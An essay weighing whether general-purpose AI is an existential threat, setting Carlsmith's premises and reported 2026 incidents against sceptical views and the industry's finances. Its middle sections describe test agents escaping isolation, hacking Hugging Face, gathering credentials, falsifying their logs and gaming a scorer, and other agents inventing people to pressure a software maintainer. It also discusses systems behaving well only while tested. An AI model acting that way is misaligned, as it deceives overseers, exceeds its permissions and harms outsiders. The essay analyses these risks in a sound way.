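# Whether AI Is an Existential Threat, and What Its Costs and Commercial Failures Tell Us About That

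## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether artificial intelligence could destroy humanity, and people on both sides now cite the industry's finances as evidence. Some argue that AI is failing as a business, so fears of extinction are hype. Others argue that catastrophe is on its way because AI costs vast sums and already does harm.

The fear that AI threatens human existence predates most of the spending on it. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) cites a 2014 warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, who asked whether people could control AI at all in the long run. In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked laboratories to pause their largest experiments.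 Two months later, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

The argument from money is newer. In *AI’s ‘existential risks’ are all hype*, Roger McNamee (2026), a former investor in Google and Facebook, comes close to the first inference. He finds the benefits of AI hard to measure and sees no sign of any business customers who pay more than it costs to serve them. He thinks the industry talked about existential risk to make AI look inevitable and to escape blame for its effects. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, an opinion piece, is closer to the second inference. It discusses an inflated AI bubble alongside AI lab researchers' own predictions of extinction, asks whether the companies are building an extinction machine, committing fraud or both, and calls all of it "clues".

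Either inference might be sound, but "failing", "harm" and "catastrophe" each have several meanings. Failing as a business, for instance, can mean that developers lose money, customers see no return, productivity does not rise or AI shares are overpriced.

### General-purpose AI

General-purpose AI is AI that can do many different kinds of task, unlike a chess program, which does only one. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with the guidance of more than 100 experts, uses essentially the same definition. It extends the definition to models such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, because scientists can adapt them to several purposes. The dispute about extinction mostly concerns the chatbots and their successors.

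Developers train these systems instead of writing out rules for them to follow. They feed a network of simple processing units enormous quantities of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the connections between the units when the network makes mistakes. Training is expensive because it needs specialised chips, large datasets and staff who are hard to find. Because developers do not write the rules, they learn what a model can do largely by testing it, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot fully predict or control how it will behave. Many newer products are "agents", systems that run code, use websites and carry out tasks with many steps under little supervision.

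### Catastrophic and existential

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Catastrophic risk is a broader term for the risk of harm on the scale of a society or more, which includes both existential catastrophes and disasters that humanity survives. Whether a catastrophe is existential depends on its permanence, not on the number of deaths.

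Three cases show how much the outcomes can differ. The dot-com crash of 2000 to 2002 ruined many internet companies and their shareholders, but the internet kept growing. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, but societies recovered. Permanent disempowerment has no historical example, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes one way it could happen. People and institutions hand one consequential decision after another to automated systems because the systems seem faster or more reliable. The institutions that let people contest those decisions weaken, until there is no realistic way to regain control. This might happen without a crash or mass death, while humans remain numerous and prosperous.

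Sienicki and Sienicki also list irreversible civilisational collapse, in which people survive but can never rebuild. This is an existential catastrophe too, since the survivors have lost any real choice about their future. Sienicki and Sienicki mainly argue that none of these outcomes follows automatically from a lesser one. Human populations are scattered and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so anyone arguing that humans would go extinct has to explain why every population would die. Evidence of a terrible disaster is not enough to show this.

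They put this in terms of probability. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about, let E be any of the permanent outcomes, and let Q be the chance that humanity avoids all of them once C has happened. Then:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that C has a 10% chance of happening and that humanity would avoid a permanent outcome in 95% of such cases. The first term is then 0.5%. The second term covers gradual disempowerment, which needs no catastrophe first. Evidence that AI could cause a disaster affects our estimate of P(C), but it may not change our estimate of Q and may tell us very little about the second term.

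Writers on both sides use these terms loosely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives examples. Among the critics, Joy Buolamwini moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without distinguishing them, and Aidan Gomez uses "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. Among those who take the danger seriously, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international report, appeared to treat "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms in a 2023 article, and a well-known overview by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues uses two of the terms without saying how they differ. To avoid this confusion, Swoboda and colleagues reserve "existential" for extinction. This is clear, but it leaves out permanent disempowerment, which many of those worried about AI consider a comparable loss.

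Even writers who define "catastrophic" disagree widely about how large the harm must be. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as its example. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets the threshold at about 10% of the world's population affected, which today means more than 800 million people. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law for developers of the most capable models, sets it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A California State Assembly committee analysis specifies that the harm must arise from a single incident. A company could therefore report a "catastrophic risk" to California that is about seven orders of magnitude below the threshold in *The AI Risk Spectrum*.

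Anyone who wants to know what a particular piece of evidence predicts needs to distinguish catastrophic and existential harms from lesser ones, because a forecast of eight billion deaths needs different support from a forecast of fifty. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not separate these harms in this way. That may well be right as advice on how to organise research, since the same flaw can produce small accidents and large ones.

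### Three kinds of cost

"AI costs too much" has at least three meanings, and they can move in opposite directions.

The first is what developers spend. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and data centres cost far more. According to Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, Anthropic, which makes Claude, has committed $1 trillion to infrastructure but has not yet made a net profit.

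What users pay for a given result is a separate matter. Suppose a law firm pays $2 for a model to draft a contract and $100 for a lawyer to correct the draft. The contract costs $102 in total, so a model that charged twice as much but made fewer mistakes might save the firm money. Users can also often get a better answer by paying for the model to compute for longer, so a price means little unless the quality of the result is also known. If McNamee is right that customers pay less than their service costs to provide, investors are covering the developer's loss and so subsidising users. Fraudsters can benefit from that subsidy as well as law firms.

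AI can also harm people who neither build nor buy it. McNamee's list includes authors and other rights holders whose copyrighted work was used as training data, which he calls theft. Such losses don't appear in a developer's accounts unless a court or regulator makes the developer pay for them, and Bengio and colleagues observe that developers currently bear only some of the potential harm from the risks they create. We therefore can't judge from a company's profits or bankruptcy how much it has harmed anyone other than its investors.

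The sceptical inference relies mainly on comparing the first kind of cost with disappointing revenue, while the alarmed inference relies on the first and third kinds.

### Symptoms and likelihood ratios

A symptom is an effect from which someone infers an underlying condition, as a doctor infers measles from a rash. BetaKit's *Why economist and author Kyla Scanlon thinks the AI bubble will pop* treats Anthropic's decision to lower its valuation target, which Reuters reported together with much wider net losses, as one more "symptom" of a bubble. The underlying condition in that case is overpriced shares. Anyone who reads the same spending as a symptom of coming catastrophe has to name a different condition, one that already exists, because a future disaster cannot cause this year's spending. One candidate would be a race in which developers neglect safety.

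Some symptoms are much stronger evidence than others. The likelihood ratio measures this strength. It is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio well above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio well below 1 counts against it, and a ratio near 1 is weak evidence either way.

In a made-up example, a patient has either influenza or a cold, and one such patient in five has influenza. If 80 of every 100 influenza patients cough and 60 of every 100 cold patients do, the ratio for a cough is 80/60, or about 1.3. Multiplying the starting odds of influenza, 1 to 4, by this ratio gives about 1.3 to 4, so a cough raises the chance of influenza from 20% to 25%. If 70 of every 100 influenza patients have a high fever and only 5 of every 100 cold patients do, the ratio for a high fever is 14, and a high fever alone would raise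 the chance from 20% to 78%.

The bottom of the fraction is easy to overlook. Most influenza patients cough, but a cough barely helps distinguish influenza from a cold, because most people with colds cough too. The starting odds also matter. If only one patient in a thousand had influenza, the chance that a patient with the fever had it would still be below 2%.

Both inferences about AI depend on a claim of this form, though it usually goes unstated. Commercial disappointment is good evidence of safety only if it is much less likely in a world where AI is dangerous than in one where it is not. Heavy spending and present harm are good evidence of approaching catastrophe only if they are much more likely in the dangerous world. Each inference requires estimating both probabilities, and people tend to skip the one for the world in which they are wrong.

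### Now, soon and ever

"Is AI dangerous?" can also mean that it is dangerous now, that it will be within the next few years, or that it could ever be. Evidence about one of these may have almost no bearing on the others.

AI already causes ordinary harms. Bengio and colleagues document its use in fraud, blackmail, sexual images made without consent, and hacking by criminal and state-linked groups. Much of the concern about existential danger is about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. Working from evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities this would take. Agents lost track of long tasks, and models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers for copies of themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research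 Priorities* (August 2026) still called current capabilities insufficient for loss of control. But it also described early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems were "an imminent concern", and singled out Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking ability, for continuous monitoring.

Opinions about whether AI will become an existential threat soon go out of date fastest. In July 2025 Brookings argued that companies were not very close to a system that could threaten humanity, partly because it saw no evidence that agents could do AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. That judgement was about the models of mid-2025, and applying it to late 2026 would require new evidence. Brookings also thought such a threat was possible one day, and that developers would eventually have to face the problem if they wanted to go on to build generally intelligent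 systems. Bengio and colleagues are less definite about timing, and consider anything from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration plausible by 2030.

McNamee's article treats these questions as one. He writes that AI "may one day be transformative" but that the current generation falls far short of that, and he suspects that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, may be a dead end. These claims are about AI now and perhaps in the near future, but the headline dismisses existential risk altogether. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told Channel 4 News that he saw a "significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity. He was referring to a super-intelligent AI that nobody has yet built, so he and McNamee could agree about every product on sale in 2026 and every company's losses and still disagree about extinction.

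## The reasons for regarding general-purpose AI as a threat to humanity

The case for danger draws on arguments about how more capable systems would behave and on evidence from today's weaker ones. Swoboda and colleagues describe two main routes to extinction, misuse and loss of control. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to do enormous harm, for instance by making a biological weapon. Loss of control could cause a catastrophe even if nobody wanted one.

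### How people could lose control

Loss of control begins with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) counts a system as planning towards an objective if treating it that way predicts its behaviour well enough. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, meets this standard, but a thermostat does not. A system can have aims in this sense without having feelings or consciousness.

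Developers have no direct way to give a system the aim "do what we want". They usually train it on a proxy that tends to accompany the behaviour they want, such as a points score or ratings from people. In an example Carlsmith gives, developers rewarded a boat-racing system for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. In another case, people rated how well a robotic hand grasped an object, and the system learned to position the hand so that it only appeared to be grasping. Developers can fix mistakes like these fairly easily once they notice them. But a more capable system can find more unanticipated ways to raise its score, and we want capable systems largely because they find solutions that we would not.

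Training selects for good performance, but many different aims can lead to the same performance. A system could therefore perform perfectly in training, and even understand exactly what its developers want, while pursuing something else. Suppose developers reward a system for reaching the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The system may learn to look for green arrows, and would then go to the wrong place in the first maze where the arrow is somewhere else. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who want sex and status and who use contraception.

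An AI system with the wrong aim would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it serves. This could do serious harm, but engineers could switch the system off and replace it. The system would be much more dangerous if it acted to stop them.

AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014, that almost any aim gives a capable planner reasons to pursue certain instrumental goals, which are goals useful for achieving other goals. Carlsmith's list, drawn from their work, includes staying in existence, keeping one's current aims, becoming more capable, developing technology and acquiring resources. A robot that fetches coffee has a reason to avoid shutdown even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. Money,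 computing power and influence over people are useful for so many purposes that having more of them would help a planner with almost any large task.

A game of hide and seek that OpenAI ran in a simulated world is a simple demonstration of this. OpenAI rewarded one team of AI players only for staying hidden and the other only for finding them. The hiders nonetheless learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place, because whoever controlled these objects tended to win. This was a toy environment, and OpenAI was not trying to discourage the behaviour, so the result shows that the incentive exists but not how hard it would be to remove.

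Carlsmith argues that whether intelligent beings seek power depends on how hard it is to get. This answers an objection many people would raise, that humans are intelligent and mostly don't try to take over the world. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but nearly everyone would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. An AI system that could gain power easily might likewise take it.

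The main argument that AI systems would seek power is that power is useful, which would be true for a planner with any history. It therefore isn't answered by the objection, made by Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun among others, that human ambition came from evolution, which AI systems have not gone through. Carlsmith takes a better version of the objection seriously. Nobody bred ambition out of humans, but developers can train AI systems not to seek power, and perhaps the systems will then never consider plans that involve it. Carlsmith thinks this might work, but he suspects it would be delicate, because the system would have to plan well in pursuit of a bad aim while consistently overlooking some of the most effective plans. He names this part of the argument as one of the places where its abstractions are most likely to mislead.

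### Why greater ability makes correction harder

Developers can correct only the mistakes they find, and a capable system might make its mistakes hard to find. If it has a bad aim and can tell that people are testing it, behaving well during the test may be the best way to pursue that aim later. Carlsmith describes a crude precedent, in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast simulated organisms reproduced by testing each mutant in isolation and deleting any that reproduced too quickly. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing during the test and resume afterwards. This required no understanding, because selection favoured those that passed. A system that understood the test could presumably evade it much better, so its good results would be weaker evidence that its aims were good.

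Developers also do not understand the systems very well. An engineer can predict how a bridge will respond to a load because she knows the physics and designed the parts, whereas AI developers can train a larger model without first understanding how the last one works. Better tools for looking inside models would help, but Carlsmith doubts they would fully solve the problem, since it may be hard to predict the decisions of something that reasons much better than we do, even when we can see its workings.

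Another reason is that trial and error works badly when one of the errors might be permanent. Aviation became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes. Unlike a crashed plane, an AI system might resist investigators and copy itself to other computers. If it also acquired resources, it could become harder to stop the longer people took to respond.

In the version that Swoboda and colleagues set out, AI systems also take over the research that produces better AI systems, and their abilities quickly far exceed ours. Carlsmith's version does not rely on this. On his account, progress could be fairly gradual, and many separate systems could together take power without any one of them dominating the world. Someone who finds a sudden leap in intelligence implausible could therefore still accept his argument.

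### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith writes about systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand the world well enough to work out what gaining or keeping power would do for them. These are the "powerful planning systems" in the table. Each probability in the table is conditional on all the earlier premises being true, so multiplying them gives the probability of the whole sequence.

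| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build powerful planning systems | 65% | 65.0% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52.0% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in such ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
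| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result was about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised it to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the separate premises, so we can't tell which he had come to find more likely.

Premises 3 and 5 lower Carlsmith's overall estimate the most. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that behaves well in every possible situation, but premise 3 concerns only the situations a system will actually encounter. Developers might manage those by limiting what the system can do, monitoring it, or giving it reasons to cooperate. On premise 5, he compares a trillion dollars of damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas. That would be terrible, but much less severe than humanity losing control of the future, and people might well respond in time to prevent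 that.

Carlsmith doesn't ask for much confidence in his 5% estimate. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He adds that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it, which may have pushed his estimate up. The estimate could also be too low. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so an argument with more steps tends to get a lower total. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, calls this bias the multiple-stage fallacy. A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, for instance if someone built such a system out of curiosity when there was little incentive to.

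Big Technology, a newsletter about the industry, goes further and calls every percentage for extinction guesswork that only looks like mathematics, though it also says dismissing the fear would be unwise. The criticism seems about right for the overall probability. The individual premises are more useful, because two people who disagree about extinction can use them to find out where they disagree.

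### Where commercial value comes in

Commercial value mainly affects premise 2, about incentives. If customers will pay a great deal for systems that can plan and act, companies have a strong reason to build them. If the commercial disappointments of recent years persuaded us to halve the probability of this premise, from 80% to 40%, the overall probability would also halve, from about 5.1% to about 2.6%. That is still a far higher chance of permanently losing control of the future than most people would accept from any other technology.

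Premise 1 also depends on money, because it requires the systems to be financially feasible to build, so an industry that ran out of funds could make it less likely too. Halving the probabilities of premises 1 and 2 would bring the total to about 1.3%. Carlsmith also mentions, under premise 3, that profitable abilities could tempt people to deploy a system they can't really control. But a system can be affordable without being profitable, and governments build many things that never make a profit. His incentives include military and political advantage as well as sales, and he counts a system as having incentives behind it even if people would prefer a safer alternative that nobody knows how to build. Premises 4 to 6 are about what the systems do once they exist, and a developer's losses would not make a misaligned system safe.

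### Certain doom and uncertain danger

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that every human being will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods. This claim is conditional, so we can't compare it directly with Carlsmith's 5%, which includes the possibility that nobody builds a dangerous system by 2070. A fairer comparison is the roughly 10% that his last four premises give if the first two are true. The two positions still differ enormously, partly because the systems Carlsmith considers are less capable than a superintelligence.

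Most of the disagreement is about premises 3 to 5. Yudkowsky and Soares think present methods would almost certainly produce AI with the wrong aims and that humanity would get no second attempt. Carlsmith thinks careful training, monitoring and warning signs could each prevent catastrophe.

Hinton and Bengio's view is closer to Carlsmith's, though their probability estimates may differ from his. They think a catastrophe is possible and that nobody knows how likely it is. Refuting the claim of near-certain death would therefore not refute their position. Someone who wants to dismiss the danger altogether has to show that the probability is very low, not just that it is well below 100%.

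### The break-in at Hugging Face

Carlsmith's examples of misbehaving AI in 2021 came mostly from games and simulations, but there is now evidence from the real world. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had reduced the usual safeguards on several models to measure how well they could hack. It had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions, shared their discoveries on an improvised message board, and also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

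OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate with another outside organisation, Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about a week of the activity. Roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The investigators had to use AI tools that were often unreliable to read much of this material, so the details are less certain than the overall scale.

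METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some of the test's 898 tasks may have had no solution, and before the incident no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had already found a way to produce the correct answers by cheating, but they reasoned that the scorer would reject answers obtained that way. The scorer made no such check, so the operation did not improve their scores.

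This is the same problem as in the boat race, but with far more capable systems, and OpenAI draws the same comparison. It supports premise 3, that well-behaved systems are harder to build than attractive ones that misbehave. OpenAI had trained these models to succeed at tasks. When it reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model involved, it found that the model had increasingly probed its surroundings for ways to cheat, and that training had then reinforced this behavior, which nobody at OpenAI wanted.

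The incident also supports the claim about instrumental goals, on which premises 3 and 4 depend. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. METR found that some agents joined the attack after recognising that it was outside the scope of their task. Agents also researched how to alter the records of their own activity, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsified passages. The agents were only pursuing a test score, but they acquired resources and tried to avoid detection, as Omohundro and Bostrom would have predicted.

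Fortune (2026) stresses that the agents had no malicious intent. A Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical account told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved with some caution. This is a useful correction to the idea of an AI that hates us, but it is less useful as reassurance. The argument for loss of control assumes that a system will do harmful things, even without malice, when they are useful for its task, and these agents did.

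Premises 4 and 5 get much less support. The damage was far less than a trillion dollars, and the main model was a research system that OpenAI did not plan to release. The agents did not work together especially well. They interfered with each other's work and ignored requests to pause. OpenAI stopped them once it understood what was happening.

That took a long time, however. Carlsmith gives premise 4 only 65% partly because he expects "warning shots", smaller failures that prompt people to act before a larger one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, by OpenAI's account, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and gaining internet access. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was, and the evaluations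 resumed. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover the agents' activity came on 19 July, after the attack.

OpenAI has since isolated the model, delayed some of its largest training runs and promised closer monitoring. The warning did lead to a response, as Carlsmith hoped, but only after outsiders had suffered a break-in. The incident shows that a company with a strong interest in noticing such behaviour can overlook it for weeks. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get", though nothing in the incident shows that it will be.

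### Agents that targeted people

A second case came to light in the same month. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise on simulated networks when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 122 runs of the exercise. Across 10 of them, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people or organisations on the internet.

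Seventeen came from Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine of the 10 runs therefore used Mythos 5. AISI used that model in 43 runs, so those nine are about one in five. That rate isn't reliable, partly because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used.

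In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI had never instructed the agent to deceive anyone, and concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. This too is evidence for premise 3 and for instrumental goals. The agent also tried to manipulate specific people who stood in its way, which was largely absent from the attack on Hugging Face.

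### How much can tests show?

Both incidents happened in tests with unusual conditions. OpenAI had reduced its safeguards, and it claims in its technical report that the guardrails in its products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off filters that normally block hacking. In some of its runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI can't say how far the agents took the situation to be fictional, and it has no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. A sceptic can reasonably argue that hacking is the expected result of giving a hacking system an impossible task and removing the protections.

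Mistaken instructions do not explain all of this behaviour, because AISI found that in some runs agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. The behaviour at OpenAI also began before the July test. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, it emerged in the research environment more than two months before the break-in, and OpenAI judged the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security.

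The objection is a good reason not to use these tests to estimate how often the agents that people use at work will attack strangers. It also bears on premise 3, because guardrails that reliably stop a system from seeking power would count as success by Carlsmith's standard. But we would want those guardrails to keep working as the systems improve, and AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on an alert human. The tests are better evidence about what the models tend to do when nothing stops them. It is now much harder than it was before 2026 to doubt that goal-directed deception of this kind would appear without someone asking for it.

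These incidents would not be very surprising even if AI were going to turn out safe. New technologies often fail in alarming ways before engineers learn to control them, and developers now have detailed records of what went wrong. The incidents are some evidence that AI will turn out to be dangerous, but much weaker evidence than they would be if newer models still misbehaved after developers had tried hard to train the misbehaviour out.

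The International AI Safety Report 2026 says that models are difficult to predict and control, which supports premise 3. But it also judges that the systems of 2025 lacked the abilities for loss of control, which means that the systems in premise 1 did not yet exist. One weakness behind that judgement was that the systems lost track of long tasks. The agents at OpenAI partly got around this by pooling their work, and kept an operation going for days that no single agent could have managed. Premise 1 therefore looks closer to being true than it did in 2025, though the operation does not show that any system can outlast a determined attempt to shut it down.

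### Misuse

The misuse route starts with a person or group that already wants to cause mass death but lacks the means. AI supplies the missing knowledge or skill, the group makes and releases a weapon, and the authorities fail to contain it. This requires neither superintelligence nor an AI with its own aims. Biological and chemical weapons cause the most concern because a small group could conceivably make them, and a contagious disease could spread far beyond where it started.

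Swoboda and colleagues cite work on two ways AI might help attackers. First, it could design more dangerous weapons. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed that an AI system for finding medicines could instead generate thousands of possible chemical warfare agents, some of them potentially deadlier than any known one. These were computer designs that someone would still have had to make, test and deliver. Second, AI could help more people use existing knowledge by explaining what would otherwise take years of training to learn. This could lead to more attacks by increasing both the number of people who try and how often they succeed.

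Developers have taken the second possibility seriously enough to set thresholds for it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice that much help. Both companies acted because they were uncertain, not because they had found that their models had passed the thresholds.

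The best direct evidence is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. It tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory biology. Among the 153 participants, it found no significant difference on its main measure between those with AI and those without. A chatbot that does well on written questions may not turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker, because knowing a procedure is a different skill from carrying it out by hand.

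This result is evidence against the fear that chatbots had already made biological weapons easy to make, but a trial of this size could miss an effect that matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trial had two equal groups and that 10% of the novices without AI would succeed. Even if AI doubled this to 20%, the trial would fail to find a statistically significant difference more often than not. We can also infer little from the result about trained biologists, who might need help with only one difficult step. The trial is a reason to lower our estimate of how much mid-2025 models help beginners, but those models are now more than a year old, and we would need a new trial to know about the models of late 2026.

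The recent evidence is stronger for hacking, another form of misuse. The skills the agents used against Hugging Face would be just as useful to a criminal or a hostile government, and neither would need the agents to be misaligned. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to reach similar ability soon.

Misuse of AI could more easily cause a disaster than human extinction. An engineered disease could kill vast numbers of people, but it could not plan around survivors who sealed their borders or developed a vaccine. Carlsmith makes a similar point about nuclear contamination, which is difficult to clean up but does not actively resist cleanup. A capable AI system seeking power would respond to what the survivors did. This is why people who worry about extinction in particular tend to worry most about loss of control, even though misuse requires less capable AI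 and could come sooner.

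## The reasons against regarding it as one

Critics dispute different parts of the case that AI is an existential threat. Some think nobody will build a powerful enough system, at least with present methods. Others expect such systems but think people will keep control of them. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, have asked whether AI could physically kill everyone even if it tried. Most of these objections have little to do with whether AI companies make money.

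### AI as a normal technology

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, have made the most developed sceptical case. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, argues that AI resembles electricity or the internet, both of which transformed society. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can stay in control of without drastic policies or a technical breakthrough, not because they think it is unimportant. They present this as the median outcome, not a certainty, and their analysis excludes military AI.

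"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes between AI methods, applications and adoption. A large language model is a method. A product that uses AI to warn hospitals about sepsis is an application. Adoption happens when doctors change how they work because of it. Methods can improve very quickly while applications and adoption take decades. Epic, a medical software company, had a sepsis predictor that looked accurate in the company's own tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their mistakes happen on real roads.

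Narayanan and Kapoor think that most of the danger from AI comes from deploying it, so these slow steps matter for safety too. They apply this to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that seizes the world's resources to make as many paperclips as possible. They argue that nobody would give such a system that much responsibility. If a robot told to get paperclips "as quickly as possible" took this too literally and stole them from a shop, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

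This is a good answer to the fear of an AI that misunderstands its instructions. It is weaker against a system that understands them but behaves only while people are watching, like the simulated organisms that stopped reproducing during Ofria's tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important engineering problem but nothing more. Developers can look inside a system, use other AI to catch it lying, and put further safeguards between it and anything it could damage. Carlsmith is less hopeful about such tools, and much of the disagreement is about how good the tools will get.

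Narayanan and Kapoor also think people should worry about power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. We have nearly the same brains as our distant ancestors but vastly more power, because we have better tools and knowledge. AI is another such tool, so we should compare an AI system with people who use AI, not with unaided people.

On this account, AI systems first gain power by becoming more capable, and then people lose control of them. Those who fear superintelligence are usually pessimistic about preventing the first step, so they try to make sure that powerful systems have goals that match ours. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing, but they want to intervene at the first step by stopping capable systems from acquiring much power. Their methods mostly come from other kinds of engineering: giving a system only the access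 its task requires, monitoring it, making its actions reversible, and installing automatic cut-offs.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that market forces should help keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo has done better than Cruise and Uber, which took more risks. The paper acknowledges that social media companies have prospered while neglecting safety, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product.

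Whether AI is an existential threat depends heavily on whether it can do things that people using AI cannot. It already can in chess, where a human partner adds almost nothing, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few important tasks are like chess. They predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They don't count experiments in which people gave up a small bonus to charity as evidence of such persuasion, since people often do that voluntarily. A system that could reliably persuade people to act against their own interests would be a serious problem for their view, because it could also persuade the people monitoring it.

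The break-in at Hugging Face casts doubt on the idea that developers can withhold power from capable systems. OpenAI was still testing the agents when they obtained access that nobody had granted. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly respond that the agents were poorly isolated and monitored, and that ordinary security work would fix much of the problem. But the incident is evidence that danger can begin before deployment.

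Catastrophic misalignment has been called a "speculative" risk in an unusual sense, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero, and further research could tell us. The example given is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. A risk can be speculative in this sense and still deserve attention, as the asteroid did.

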